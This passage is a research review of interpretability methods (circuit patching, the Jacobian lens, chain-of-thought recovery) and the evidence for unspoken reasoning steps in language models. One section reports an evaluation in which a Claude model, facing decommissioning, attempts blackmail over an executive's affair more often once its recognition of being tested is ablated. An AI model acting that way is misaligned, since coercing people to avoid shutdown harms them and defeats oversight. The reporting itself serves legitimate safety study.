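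These counts probably exaggerate the variety of mechanisms, because two circuits count separately even if they differ only by one idle connection. A circuit that computes XOR when the rest of the network is removed also may not be the one the full network relies on. Méloux and colleagues also accept that language models may differ from toy networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

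*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a reason to expect that a sufficient activation doesn't reveal the model's usual mechanism. It proves that a task can have several circuits that share few connections and still reproduce the model's behaviour. A large model has so many possible circuits that some very different ones must produce nearly the same final vector. If the right answer leads by a large enough margin, the small differences between those vectors don't change the prediction. However, this is a counting argument, and circuits that match by coincidence on one set of prompts might make different predictions on another.

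A more direct example is earlier work on Llama-2 7B, described by Makou and colleagues, which found that several circuits write the answer token in parallel during a chain of thought.

One response is that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets us predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues take this seriously and note that Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly on these grounds. The standard is reasonable for someone who wants to change an answer, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen when one circuit fails, because that depends on whether the model is also running the others.

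### Counting sufficient sets of neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) looked for alternatives in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The prompts asked questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to identify Simba without writing the name. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and, only at the last token of the prompt, replaced their activations with those from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar", or the equivalent for other questions. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

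Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. A small margin takes fewer neurons to overcome. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, and identified the non-overlapping subsets from the margin without checking what the model would write.

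The results don't show that these neurons normally carry "Simba" as an intermediate step. If they did, we might expect supplying "Simba" to leave the answer as "Scar". The copied activations come from just before the model answers "Simba" to the simpler question, so they may only cause later layers to output that name. Some of the effect was disruption, since copying the same neurons' activations from an unrelated two-step question removed 85–92% of the margin in the median case.

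### Repairing one prompt without changing another

An activation may restore an answer because it carries a step of the computation, or because it puts back general information about the prompt. Moving it to a prompt that asks for something else can help separate these explanations. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, distinguishes four kinds of evidence about an attention head. Besides necessity and decodability, they are:

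- Ablation reversal means that putting the head's own activation back into the same prompt repairs the damage.
- Cross-prompt transfer means that copying the activation from a prompt that asks for one computation makes the model carry it out in a prompt that asks for another.

Restoring an activation at every token would undo the ablation by definition, so Quirke restored it only at the prompt's tokens or only at the answer's tokens. This shows when the model needs the activation.

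The study tested Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five types of task: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as whether they are odd or even, dates, and times. The models answered directly. The full transfer test was run on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. It included controls in which the two prompts asked for the same computation, had the same answer, or were identical.

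One head in Qwen's first layer looked like a good candidate for selecting addition or subtraction in questions about time. Restoring its activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, compared with 6% at the answer's tokens. Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely.

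A control suggests that the head carried general information about the prompt its activation was copied from, rather than part of the addition. When that prompt asked for the same computation as the target, the log-probability of its answer also rose, by 1.338. Scores for unrelated answers rose too. This explanation is plausible for a head in the first layer, where the model has computed very little.

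Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads for which restoring the prompt's tokens repaired at least 70% of the damage. Five had almost no effect in another prompt or lowered the score of the answer they should have raised. The other three had broad effects like those of the time head. No tested head passed all four tests.

An effect can also carry over to new questions simply because the neurons have a similar effect on every question. In a separate experiment on questions about capital cities, Yavuz zeroed 12 neurons, which reduced the right answer's margin by 27%, and by 24% on new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values hardly varied. The neurons weren't carrying information about any particular city.

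### Function vectors

Some activations carry a task into a new prompt. A function vector is a direction computed from a model's activations on worked examples of a task. Adding it to the model's activations on another prompt makes the model perform the same task. Quirke used this method, from Todd and colleagues (2024), to check that the tests could detect transfer. In Qwen, adding a function vector for a comparison task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 on a prompt that didn't fully specify the task.

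The same vector failed when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, where the success rate was 0 with or without it. Supplying a missing task seems easier than replacing one the prompt already states, and the attention-head tests all required replacement. Those tests may therefore have failed because the heads don't carry the computation, or because this kind of edit can't override the rest of the prompt.

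To see whether overriding is possible in principle, Quirke trained a tiny transformer to add and subtract single digits. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact signal for the operation in its residual stream. Adding the opposite signal raised the share of answers that followed the new operation from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random control. This shows that overriding can work with a residual-stream direction in a toy model, but not that the test would detect a similar signal in Qwen's attention heads.

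### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An activation is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is what it contributes to the computation. Several roles may be compatible with the same experimental effect, so they advise researchers to state the proposed role and work out what it predicts, including when the effect should appear, which later activations should change and which should stay the same.

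In ordinary runs, the output of the layer-8 MLP neurons in GPT-2 differs only slightly between the two name orders, and copying all the neurons doesn't help change the answer. Both results count against the idea that later heads normally get the name order from these neurons. The time head in Qwen doesn't seem to select the operation, because a control prompt with the same operation as the target had a larger effect than an addition prompt. Ablating the head damages time arithmetic, so it is causally relevant, but its role is better described as keeping general information about the prompt available.

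The evidence that function vectors play a specific role is stronger, because adding one can make a model perform a task that the prompt doesn't specify. But the vector in Qwen had no effect when it conflicted with an explicit instruction, so it may be only one influence on which task the model performs.

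## Which unspoken reasoning steps depend on activations we can read?

In the Lima example, "Peru" is a reasoning step that never appears in the text. To show that a real model takes such a step, researchers must find it among the activations, replace it, and check whether the model continues from the replacement. Yavuz's edits changed the answers to two-step questions, but they may only have made the model more likely to name a different character.

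In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) got further with Anthropic's Claude models. They developed a way to list the words associated with an activation, then edited those words inside the model and recorded its answers. Most of their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and concern computation the model doesn't write out.

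### The Jacobian lens

A probe can find only the concept that researchers trained it to find, but the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, doesn't require them to choose a concept in advance. For any activation, it ranks every token in the vocabulary by how much the activation tends to make the model write that token, either next or later in the text.

Suppose an experimenter nudges the residual stream at one layer and measures how far the final-layer residual stream moves. The ratio of the two changes is a slope, and a Jacobian is the table of slopes for every pair of input and output numbers. The slopes differ from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged them over 1,000 prompts:

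$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; i \leq j}{\text{mean}}\; \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial h_{\ell,i}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,i}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, and $f_j$ is the final-layer residual stream at position $j$, which is the same position or a later one. To read an activation $h_\ell$, they compute

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

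The model's final rescaling step is "norm", the matrix $W_U$ turns the rescaled residual stream into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The lens replaces all the remaining layers with one average matrix.

Because the lens averages over prompts, it tends to find directions that make the model more likely to mention a word in many contexts. If a small push along one direction raises the score of "spider" at a rate of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another, the average is 2, and the lens links that direction to "spider". A direction with rates of 4 and −4 averages 0, so the lens misses it even though it strongly affects the word's score on both prompts.

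Two older methods also turn activations into lists of words. The logit lens leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies $W_U$ directly, which works well only in later layers. The tuned lens learns a separate map for each layer that predicts the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer instead of the steps. On one two-step question, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer "red", at successively later layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. (The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.)

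At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, called a J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so a mixture of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as everything that can be made by adding positive amounts of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the mixture of this kind that is closest to the activation. These components typically account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

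### Replacing "spider" with "ant"

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. This alone shows only that the word can be decoded from those layers.

To test whether the model uses it, the researchers exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the residual stream:

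$$h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right), \qquad V = [v_s \;\; v_t], \quad c = V^{\dagger}h$$

Here $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the J-lens vectors for the two words, $c$ holds the amount of each in the activation, $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse that computes those amounts, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If the activation contains 4 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edit subtracts $3v_s$ and adds $3v_t$. The part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. Making this swap at every token position changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

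The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The swap made the answer that fit the replacement the model's top-ranked answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These are sufficiency results. Supplying "ant" in place of "spider" is enough to produce "6", as long as later layers can still get from an animal to its number of legs. The results don't show that the model needed "spider" to answer "8", because the swap supplies misleading information as well as removing "spider".

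The "ant" vector might also contain a little "6", in which case the swap could work by inserting the new answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which the two edits worked. If the "ant" swap worked only by inserting the answer, both edits should take effect at the same depth. In successful cases, the edit to the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier.

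An arithmetic prompt gives better evidence that the model continues from the replacement. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 passes through 21 and 42 before it reaches 49. Gurnee and colleagues replaced one intermediate value at a time:

- Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7.
- Replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7.
- Replacing "doubled", a word the lens had also shown, with "tripled" made it favour 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

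Substituting the number 63 led to two different answers depending on which step it replaced, and each was the answer that the remaining steps would give. It's hard to see how an edit that only made a particular output more likely could do this. In Opus 4.5, the researchers also changed the intermediate values without using the lens, by adding average differences between activations from other sums. Those edits worked at about the layers where the lens first showed each number.

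The swaps are much less reliable for some concepts. In another test, prompts named a country, month, animal or number and asked for a fact about it. Swapping the named item redirected 76 of 192 answers, and doubling the swap's strength raised that to 101. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. Swapping the 4 or the 17 in the arithmetic prompt also had almost no effect, although the model clearly used both. The model may handle small numbers given in the prompt through activations that the lens doesn't capture.

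### Does the rest of the activation carry the step too?

The 90% of the activation outside the J-space might carry the same concept, so a successful swap doesn't show that the J-space matters more. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a representation of each unspoken concept without using the lens. To represent China, for instance, they averaged activations over varied prompts that imply China and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split each representation into its J-space component, which typically held 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder.

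They swapped each part separately on 90 two-step questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers redirected |
|---|---|
| the J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| the J-space component of the averaged representation | 61% |
| the remainder | 28% |
| the remainder, with the J-space amounts held fixed | 6% |

Swapping the small component had as much effect as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves, while swapping the much larger remainder had less than half as much. The last row tests for mediation, or whether one activation affects the answer through another. Swapping the remainder could cause later layers to compute the new concept and write it into the J-space. To prevent that, the researchers clamped the relevant J-space amounts, resetting them to their values from the unedited run. This removed most of the remaining effect.

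Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space component mediates the reasoning. The first three rows support this well. The clamp result is harder to interpret because the values from the unedited run still represent the original concept. If the edit is meant to change China to France, the clamp keeps China in the J-space at full strength. The 6% therefore shows that the remainder can rarely override an intact J-space, but the remainder could still contribute when both represent the same concept. Clamping the J-space to an average over many concepts would be a fairer test of the remainder's contribution.

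### Removing what the lens can read

To test necessity, the researchers ablated the J-space while the model worked on fourteen kinds of task. They found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position in a chosen range of layers, and removed the activation's component along each. They exempted any token that was among the ten most likely outputs of the unedited run, because removing the answer itself would lower the score even if the reasoning were intact.

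The three strengths of ablation differed in the range of layers they covered. The heaviest reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from almost perfect to near zero. It hardly affected sentiment classification, judgements of grammar, multiple-choice questions, picking the odd one out, or extracting answers from a passage. But it made the model much worse than the smaller, unablated Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, answering trivia questions and writing sonnets.

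On ordinary text, the ablation usually changed little. When it did change the model's prediction, the output often remained fluent but became more generic, for example when the model no longer tracked the nationality of the botanist associated with a species name.

The tasks the model could still do are good evidence against general damage. The random-direction control is weaker evidence, partly because it covered only the medium range of layers, whereas accuracy came closest to zero at the heavy setting. Removing a random direction also usually removes much less of an activation than removing one of the ten most active J-lens vectors, so a fair control has to remove an equal amount. In separate tests of how Claude describes experiences, the researchers matched the size of the change, and the controls had little effect.

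Gurnee and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that flexible reasoning needs the J-space and automatic processing doesn't. But in the five tasks where performance held up, the prompt also contains the answer or limits it to a few options, while the tasks where performance fell require the model to produce its own answer. Performance fell on trivia questions, which mostly require recalling one fact, but held up on multiple-choice exam questions. J-lens vectors are directions that make a model write particular words, so removing them may interfere with producing words as well as with reasoning. The exemption covers likely next tokens, but not a word that the model will need several tokens later. Giving the model the same two-step questions with a choice of answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

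The results on the GSM8K maths problems favour the reasoning explanation. The ablation reduced performance substantially less when the model wrote out a chain of thought than when it answered the same problems directly. If the ablation mainly interfered with producing words, it should have harmed the long written solutions more. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model writing out its steps no longer has to hold them in the J-space. This fits the data, but the ablation tests only whether the model still answers correctly, not whether it gets the answer from the written steps.

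In this experiment, the researchers removed ten J-space vectors at a time, although about 25 were typically active, and they exempted the most likely outputs. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates this by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely. An ablation that leaves some of a concept in place can make the concept look less necessary than it is.

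### An activation needed for avoiding a word but not for saying it

Whether an ablation does harm can also depend on which layers are ablated and what the model is asked. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. They used 63 items on which the unedited model reliably did both.

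Removing the "France" vector from layers 75–92 made the model less likely to say "France", whether it was told to name the country or avoid naming it. Removing the vector from layers 38–54 left naming almost unchanged, but the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. An equally large edit to another concept in the same category raised the failure rate only slightly. So the early activation is necessary for avoiding the word but not for saying it, which a test of naming alone would have missed.

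The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, which the paper's title refers to. In this theory, the brain broadcasts a small amount of selected information to many specialised systems. They describe a related test in their part of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. The model reads sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of irrelevant words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired prediction of the last word when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. This suggests that even a simple association may need the J-space when the model has to carry it across intervening words.

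### Readable but unused, and used but unreadable

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model uses a concept in every task where the lens shows it. They chose eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For one passage, which was in Spanish, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question.

After the swap, the model answered "French" when asked to name the language of the passage. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers inserted. Across the eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, but the swap affected only the answers that named the language or an author.

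The placement of the swap may partly explain this. The researchers edited the question's tokens, so the model could still attend to the Spanish words in the passage. Someone can continue a text in its language without using the language's name. The result shows only that continuation doesn't depend on the word "Spanish" at those positions, not that it doesn't depend on the J-space.

In a second experiment, the model needed information that the lens barely showed. The researchers used eleven passages with lines of roughly equal width. To continue a passage and break the line in the right place, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. The model did this well, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one passage, and the model answered "46". When they asked for the first letter of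 the count, even more numbers appeared, and the model answered "F" for "forty-six".

They then swapped every count in the forties for the matching one in the sixties, this time at every token position.

| Task | Is the concept in the lens? | Does the swap change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| name the passage's language | yes | yes |
| name an author who wrote in that language | yes | yes |
| continue the passage | yes | no |
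| notice a sentence in another language | yes | no |
| state the line's length | yes | yes, from 46 to 65 |
| give the first letter of the length | yes | yes, from F to S |
| break the line at the right width | almost never | no |

In the last row, the model broke its lines correctly while the lens showed no count. The swap result adds little to this finding. If the activation contains almost none of either number, exchanging the two amounts barely changes it, so we would expect the swap to have no effect.

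Dehaene and Naccache interpret the line-length results as evidence that the same information passes from automatic to accessible use when a task requires it. The experiments support a change in what the lens can read, but they don't show how it happens. The model might move an existing count into the J-space or compute the length again in a different form. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

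### "Not in the J-space" does not mean "not represented"

Like line width, grammar can be represented without appearing in the lens. The researchers trained probes for properties such as verb tense and removed the J-space component from each. A past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's output by six standard deviations, but the word "past" remained far down the lens's list.

The opposite also happened when the model was told to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python: "python" appeared much more strongly in the lens, but the probe for Python code hardly moved. The lens was showing the language the model had been asked to imagine, while the probe was tracking the code's actual language.

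A more basic restriction is that the lens has one vector per token, so it has none for a word that the model splits into several tokens. If an unspoken step is "photosynthesis", the lens can show only the fragment "phot". Swapping the fragments that begin "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German.

Gurnee and colleagues built a second tool, the template lens, to find out whether the concept was missing or the J-lens just had no word for it. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word, averaged the activations at the point where it would come next, and compared them with the averages for other words. Swapping the composers' templates did change the answer to "German". On 126 two-step questions, the J-lens found fewer intermediate concepts the longer the words were,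 while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Some of the J-lens's failures therefore come from its limited vocabulary. But the template lens is designed to predict upcoming words, and it sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

In the first third of the model's layers, the lens's lists are mostly noise. Those layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the average slopes may be a poor guide so far from the output. The researchers say they can't tell which. They usually intervene from about layer 38 to layer 92, so these experiments would miss any step the model completes before layer 38.

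### A partial replication

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to test the method on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In the same collection of commentaries, Nanda reports that they built a lens from only 25 prompts and reproduced the results on translation-like prompts and misspelled words. They also count a word-association test as a success despite low scores, because their data accepted only one correct answer.

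The results on two-step questions didn't replicate well. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the final answer always worked better. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept had worked better at some layers, which was the main evidence that the model reaches the intermediate step before the answer. The results on poetry and arithmetic didn't replicate at all.

Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. "France" and "Paris" may lie along related directions, so that Paris is roughly "something French" plus "a capital city". A model could then find both parts at once and add them, without first identifying the country. Swapping France for China would change the answer even though the model never took two steps. Nanda thinks Claude is unlikely to work this way because of the difference in timing, and attributes the poetry and arithmetic failures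 to experimental error or a weaker model. These explanations are reasonable, but the team hasn't tested them, so the evidence for *sequential* unspoken steps still comes mainly from Claude.

Nanda is still convinced that models store intermediate results in a form that many later computations can use, and he regards the J-lens as a rough way of reading them. Errors in the J-lens vectors should matter more for interventions than for reading, because ablating with an imperfect vector leaves some of the concept in place and also disturbs unrelated activations. An ablation could therefore fail because the vector was poor, and any harm it causes could come partly from the disturbance.

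### When the model can also write the step down

One of the paper's ablations tested Sonnet 4.5 while it reasoned in writing. In the test scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to decommission the model that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues ablated the vectors for these and related words, such as "simulation" and "benchmark", and ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times.

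Without the ablation, the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail. With the ablation, it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds. The researchers conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour.

Nanda finds the words in the lens persuasive but is less convinced by the ablation. Removing the vector for "fake" makes the model less likely to write "fake", and what it writes affects everything that follows. Forbidding those words in the output might also have greatly reduced the number of runs that mentioned a test. The ablation shows that these directions matter for the behaviour, but not whether they matter because of something the model computed silently or because they determined what it wrote and then read.

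An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the ablated and unedited models the same opening paragraphs of reasoning, with no mention of a test, and comparing what they do next. If the ablation still made blackmail more likely, the missing mention of a test couldn't explain the difference, because it would be missing for both models.

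## Why can written reasoning continue after its internal signals are disturbed?

Self-repair has to happen within one forward pass, but a chain of thought can take thousands of passes, and each one gives the model another chance to recover. Suppose a model has just written "12 pens make 4 groups of 3", and an experimenter erases the activation that represents the 4. At the next token, the model can read the "4" in the text and form the activation again. It could also recount the groups from the question, or detect an error and start over. It may also have already computed the final answer, 8 dollars. The final answer is the same in each case, so a correct answer doesn't show what happened to the erased activation.

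Removing J-space vectors hurt Claude's performance on GSM8K less when it wrote out its steps, and any of these explanations could account for that. The studies below also concern written text, though some of the signals they examine exist before the model writes anything.

### What a later step can read

To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, software keeps some of the activations from earlier positions in a cache, which attention heads read from. A written step therefore leaves behind both words and cached activations. When an experimenter disturbs an activation, the cache may change immediately, but the words change only if the model picks a different token.

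The written steps affect the reasoning that follows them. When *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) replaced intermediate results in written chains, the later steps and final answers often changed to match.

Cached activations can carry information that the words don't. *MEMENTO* (2026) trained models to write their reasoning in blocks and summarise each one, and the software then hid the original block. When the researchers kept the words of a summary but recomputed its cached activations without the original block, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. These models had learned to work from summaries, so they may rely on the cache more than ordinary models do. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) found much less carry-over in a small Qwen3 model. Steering the model at paragraph breaks left edited activations in the cache, but they barely changed later tokens.

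*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that brief steering at the start of an answer could still affect how a model formatted its final answer after a stretch of reasoning. The researchers can't tell whether a lasting internal state or the first few words carried the effect.

### Disturbing the text itself

The largest test of recovery changed the words and left the activations alone. For this study, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, used nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They chose 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved. They cut each model's own chain of thought at five points, between 10% and 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes:

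- two harmless ones, which added a correct step from another model or paraphrased everything written so far;
- two kinds of noise, which scattered random characters through the last step or replaced it with a paragraph from Wikipedia;
- three misleading ones, which added a wrong step, added an invented mathematical fact, or replaced the last step with the opening of an unrelated chain of thought.

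The model then continued from the altered text eight times. On nearly all problems, most models got the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least. In a harder test on the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, separated by paragraphs of the model's own reasoning. Between one wrong step and five, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.1% for QwQ-32B and from 63.4% to 45.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

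The models wrote extra text to recover. Inserting a wrong step made the chain 9–32% longer in eight of the nine models, and inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made it 53–665% longer across all nine. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote roughly four to seven times as much, depending on the kind of change. Even a correct step from another model lengthened the chain, so the extra length isn't a good measure of how hard an error was to fix.

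The models often responded to a disturbance with remarks like "Wait, that's not quite right". A classifier labelled 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed chains as expressing doubt. The share rose sharply after noise and misleading steps, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing lowered the share to 7.6% and caused the most consistent fall in accuracy. It also shortened the chain in seven models but more than tripled its length in the other two.

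Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is a central recovery mechanism. To test this, they added the word "Wait" after each change to the reasoning. On the logic problems, this increased the share of problems that models usually got right by up to 20.5 percentage points when the change was the opening of an unrelated reasoning chain, but by less than 1 point when it was a wrong step. Most models had little room to improve after a wrong step, but the result suggests that "Wait" helps models return to the question more than it helps them find an error.

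The researchers also trained probes to tell altered chains from unaltered ones, using the residual stream at the point where the model resumed. The probes worked best on paraphrased text, reaching 0.996 accuracy in later layers. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that models represent their own style of reasoning differently from others. But paraphrasing rewrote the whole chain up to that point, while the other changes affected only one step, so paraphrasing gave the probes more to detect. Paraphrasing was the easiest change to decode and also the one that reduced doubt, so a model can carry a clear signal that its text has changed without reacting to it.

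### Ignoring an error, correcting it or following it

A model that reaches the right answer after a wrong step may have corrected the step or never used it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to separate these cases. They changed one step in a correct chain of thought, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Another language model then judged whether the first had ignored the error, explicitly corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B on grade-school maths (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU) and harder reasoning puzzles (BBH).

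| Problems | Accuracy without the change | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Reached a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the most reliable because the wrong answers didn't depend on how the judge's instructions were worded. When Jia and Mu reworded those instructions, the share of right-answer continuations that counted as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Human annotators also saw fewer corrections than the original judge did. The wrong answers show that the model relies more on the written steps when the task is harder for it. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but 64.5% on multistep arithmetic from BBH.

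A model that ignores an altered step may still have used the original step in the first run. In the second run, it still has the question and the earlier steps, so it may have worked out the result another way. A correction like "the problem says 3, not 7" shows that the question is still available to it.

Probes could predict which of the three outcomes would follow, but steering along the probe's direction never changed the outcome in 11,556 runs. Steering along eight directions at once changed the outcome in about a quarter of the wrong-answer cases. There is therefore only limited evidence that these directions determine the outcome.

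Both studies used problems that the model could already solve, but models are much worse at recovering from their own mistakes. *SteadyThought* (2026) selected cases where a model's first line of thought was wrong and had the model continue from it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output reached the right answer in 13.2% of cases, and Qwen3-8B in 23.5%. These problems were probably harder for the models, since they had already gone wrong on them. Still, we can't infer how often a model will catch its own errors from its near-perfect recovery from inserted ones.

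### Recovering while the steering continues

In the text experiments, the disturbance ends before the model resumes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) continued the disturbance throughout the response. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, and added a sparse-autoencoder feature for an unrelated topic at every generated token. The responses are ordinary explanations, not chains of thought before an answer, but the models can still read what they have written, as they can in a chain of thought.

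In one case, the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards a feature for body positions. Its explanation of probability began with standing, sitting and lying down. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation that still mentioned Snell's law from optics. The judge scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. In 3.8% of all steered responses, its last attempt scored higher than its first. The four smaller models did this in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. These figures leave out any recovery without an explicit restart.

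McKenzie and colleagues looked for features that contribute to restarting by comparing activations on matching question-answer pairs with those on shuffled pairs. They found 26 and set them to zero during steering. The restart rate fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, a reduction of about 25%, and the rate of successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Setting random features of similar frequency and strength to zero didn't reduce successful restarts. On 20 new prompts, setting the selected features to zero reduced successful restarts by 30–45%.

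This is good evidence that the features contribute to restarting, but not that restarting requires them. If every restart had needed them, the rate would have fallen to about zero. The averages show only that at least a quarter of the original restarts would not have happened without the features. Other features may also trigger restarts.

It is also unclear what the features represent. About half were more active on off-topic text and the other half on relevant text. Ablating either half reduced successful restarts, so the features don't form a simple detector of irrelevant text.

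A model may not need to detect the steering to restart. When the researchers copied the off-topic openings into a run without steering and let the model continue, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% on the same prompts with steering. About 95% of the restarts without steering succeeded, compared with about half of those with steering. Reading the off-topic text was enough to trigger a restart, and the steering seems to have made restarting harder.

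But the words may not fully explain how the model stays on topic afterwards. In a third test, the researchers scored the relevance of text written under steering. It scored 8.7 with no opening supplied and 30.4 after a relevant opening written without steering. The text that naturally followed a restart scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent relevant text explains about half of the improvement. The other half may partly reflect how they chose the cases. They included only restarts that had already improved the answer, which favours the natural text over a new continuation.

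### Removing written steps

Another way to test a chain of thought is to delete steps and see whether the model still reaches the answer. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) did this with five reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. They kept only problems that a model solved with a chain of thought and usually failed without one.

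The researchers first removed steps that gave away the answer, and cut each chain at the earliest point where the model could answer correctly. Then they deleted steps one at a time. After each deletion, they added words such as "So the answer is" and sampled five answers. They kept the deletion if at least four answers were right and the shortened text was still reasonably likely given the question. The second condition prevents the procedure from keeping only a single unexplained sentence that happens to lead to the answer.

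The order of deletion matters, so the researchers compared three ways of choosing it. In the activation-based method, they used gradients to estimate how much small changes to a step's input vectors would affect the probabilities of later steps, then tried deleting the least influential steps first. In the text-based method, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the chain and ranked the steps. The third method ordered the steps randomly.

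| Ranking method | Steps left, as a share of the shortened chain |
|---|---|
| activation-based | 18–31% |
| random | 22–33% |
| Gemini's reading of the text | 31–43% |

The activation-based method left the fewest steps in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset, but its advantage over random order in those nine was only 2–4 percentage points. Random order did better in the tenth, OLMo-3-7B on the harder dataset. Most of the reduction therefore occurs because researchers can remove many steps whichever order they choose.

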